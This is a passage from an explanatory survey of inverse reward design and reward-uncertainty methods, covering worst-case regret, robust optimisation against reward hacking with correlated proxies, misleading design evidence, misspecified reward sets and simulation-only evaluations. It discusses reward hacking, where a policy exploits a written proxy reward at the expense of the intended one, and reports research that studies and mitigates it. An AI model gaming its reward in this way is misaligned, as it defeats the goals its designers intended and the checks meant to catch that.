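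Minimising worst-case regret can also make the robot less cautious. If route C is closed and route B is lengthened to 24 m, a robot that plans for the worst-case cost still takes B, because B costs 24 and A could cost 30. But B's regret could be as high as 14, if vases don't matter, while A's is at most 6. A robot that minimises its worst-case regret therefore takes A and breaks the vase.

Lazzati and Metelli define the uninformativeness of the feedback as the smallest achievable worst-case loss. In the original room, it is 4. If an engineer can't accept a possible loss of 4, the robot needs more feedback before it sets off. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another, and they illustrate it with one small experiment.

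*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes that the intended reward has a known correlation with the written one over the behaviour of a reference policy. It then trains a policy to do well under the worst reward that meets this condition, without inferring anything from a design setting. In places the reference policy never visits, the worst reward can be arbitrarily low, so training strongly discourages the new policy from going there.

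Because this can make the policy too cautious, the paper also tests a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. In the traffic and epidemic simulations, this narrower version had the best worst-case results when the intended reward used only those features. When the intended reward also used features missing from training, the narrower version's results got worse, while the broader version's hardly changed. Narrowing the candidates therefore reduces unnecessary caution but gives less protection against a forgotten feature, the problem inverse reward design was meant to solve.

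*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead applies caution during training by weakening learning updates where the written reward is likely to be far from the intended one.

### When the evidence misleads

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward worked nearly perfectly in the design setting. Suppose the design room had a vase on route A, and the engineer didn't notice the robot breaking it. Under this assumption, with only A and B to choose from and β = 1, an engineer who valued the vase at 20 would write a cost function that leads to A about once in 9 million attempts, while an engineer who didn't care about vases would do so 98% of the time. The robot therefore treats the unnoticed failure as evidence that the damage was acceptable, and becomes almost certain that vases don't matter. With β = 0.1, the evidence that the engineer doesn't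 care about vases is only about 3.6 to 1, so a low β limits the harm from such mistakes but also slows all other learning.

More than half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' user study made this kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model treats a designer's errors as independent, and suggest models that allow for systematic biases, such as everyone forgetting the same hazard.

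The robot also needs an accurate record of the design setting. If the engineer considered vases and decided they were worthless, a robot whose record wrongly shows an empty room will take unnecessary detours around them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that, given the intended reward, the written reward does not depend on the environment. If that were true of real designers, the robot could not use the design setting to infer what they had overlooked.

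The list of candidate rewards has to include something close to the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, where probably no weighted sum would represent what the designer wants. A wrong list can also make the robot overconfident. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' tests, the intended reward depended on combinations of features, but the inference allowed only simple weighted sums. The robot's uncertainty shrank as it asked questions, but its regret in new environments stayed high, so an engineer could not have detected the failure from the uncertainty alone.

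### Computing cost and tests on real robots

Each round of He and Dragan's method requires a separate plan for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment, so 1,000 rewards and 100 environments would require 100,000 plans. They made this manageable with a gradient-based planner that solves many problems at once, but that kind of planner doesn't work for every robot. If each plan required training a policy by reinforcement learning, they consider the direct approach intractable. Mindermann and colleagues save time in their method by planning in advance for a small pool of rewards and reusing the results.

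Planning with several rewards is also a burden while the robot is moving. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) avoid this by choosing one cautious reward before the robot sets off. Their method learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward. If the uncertainty about a terrain's weight exceeds a threshold set by the engineer, the robot uses the lowest weight on its list. Otherwise, it uses the average. In a simulated village, their ground robot completely avoided the dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios.

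None of these experiments used a physical robot. The Jaco arm, the merging cars and the ground robot were simulated, and the 2026 work on correlated proxies used Pan and colleagues' benchmark simulations, a tomato-watering grid and a language model. A physical robot would also have to detect the vase, because planning for the worst candidate won't protect glass that its camera misses.
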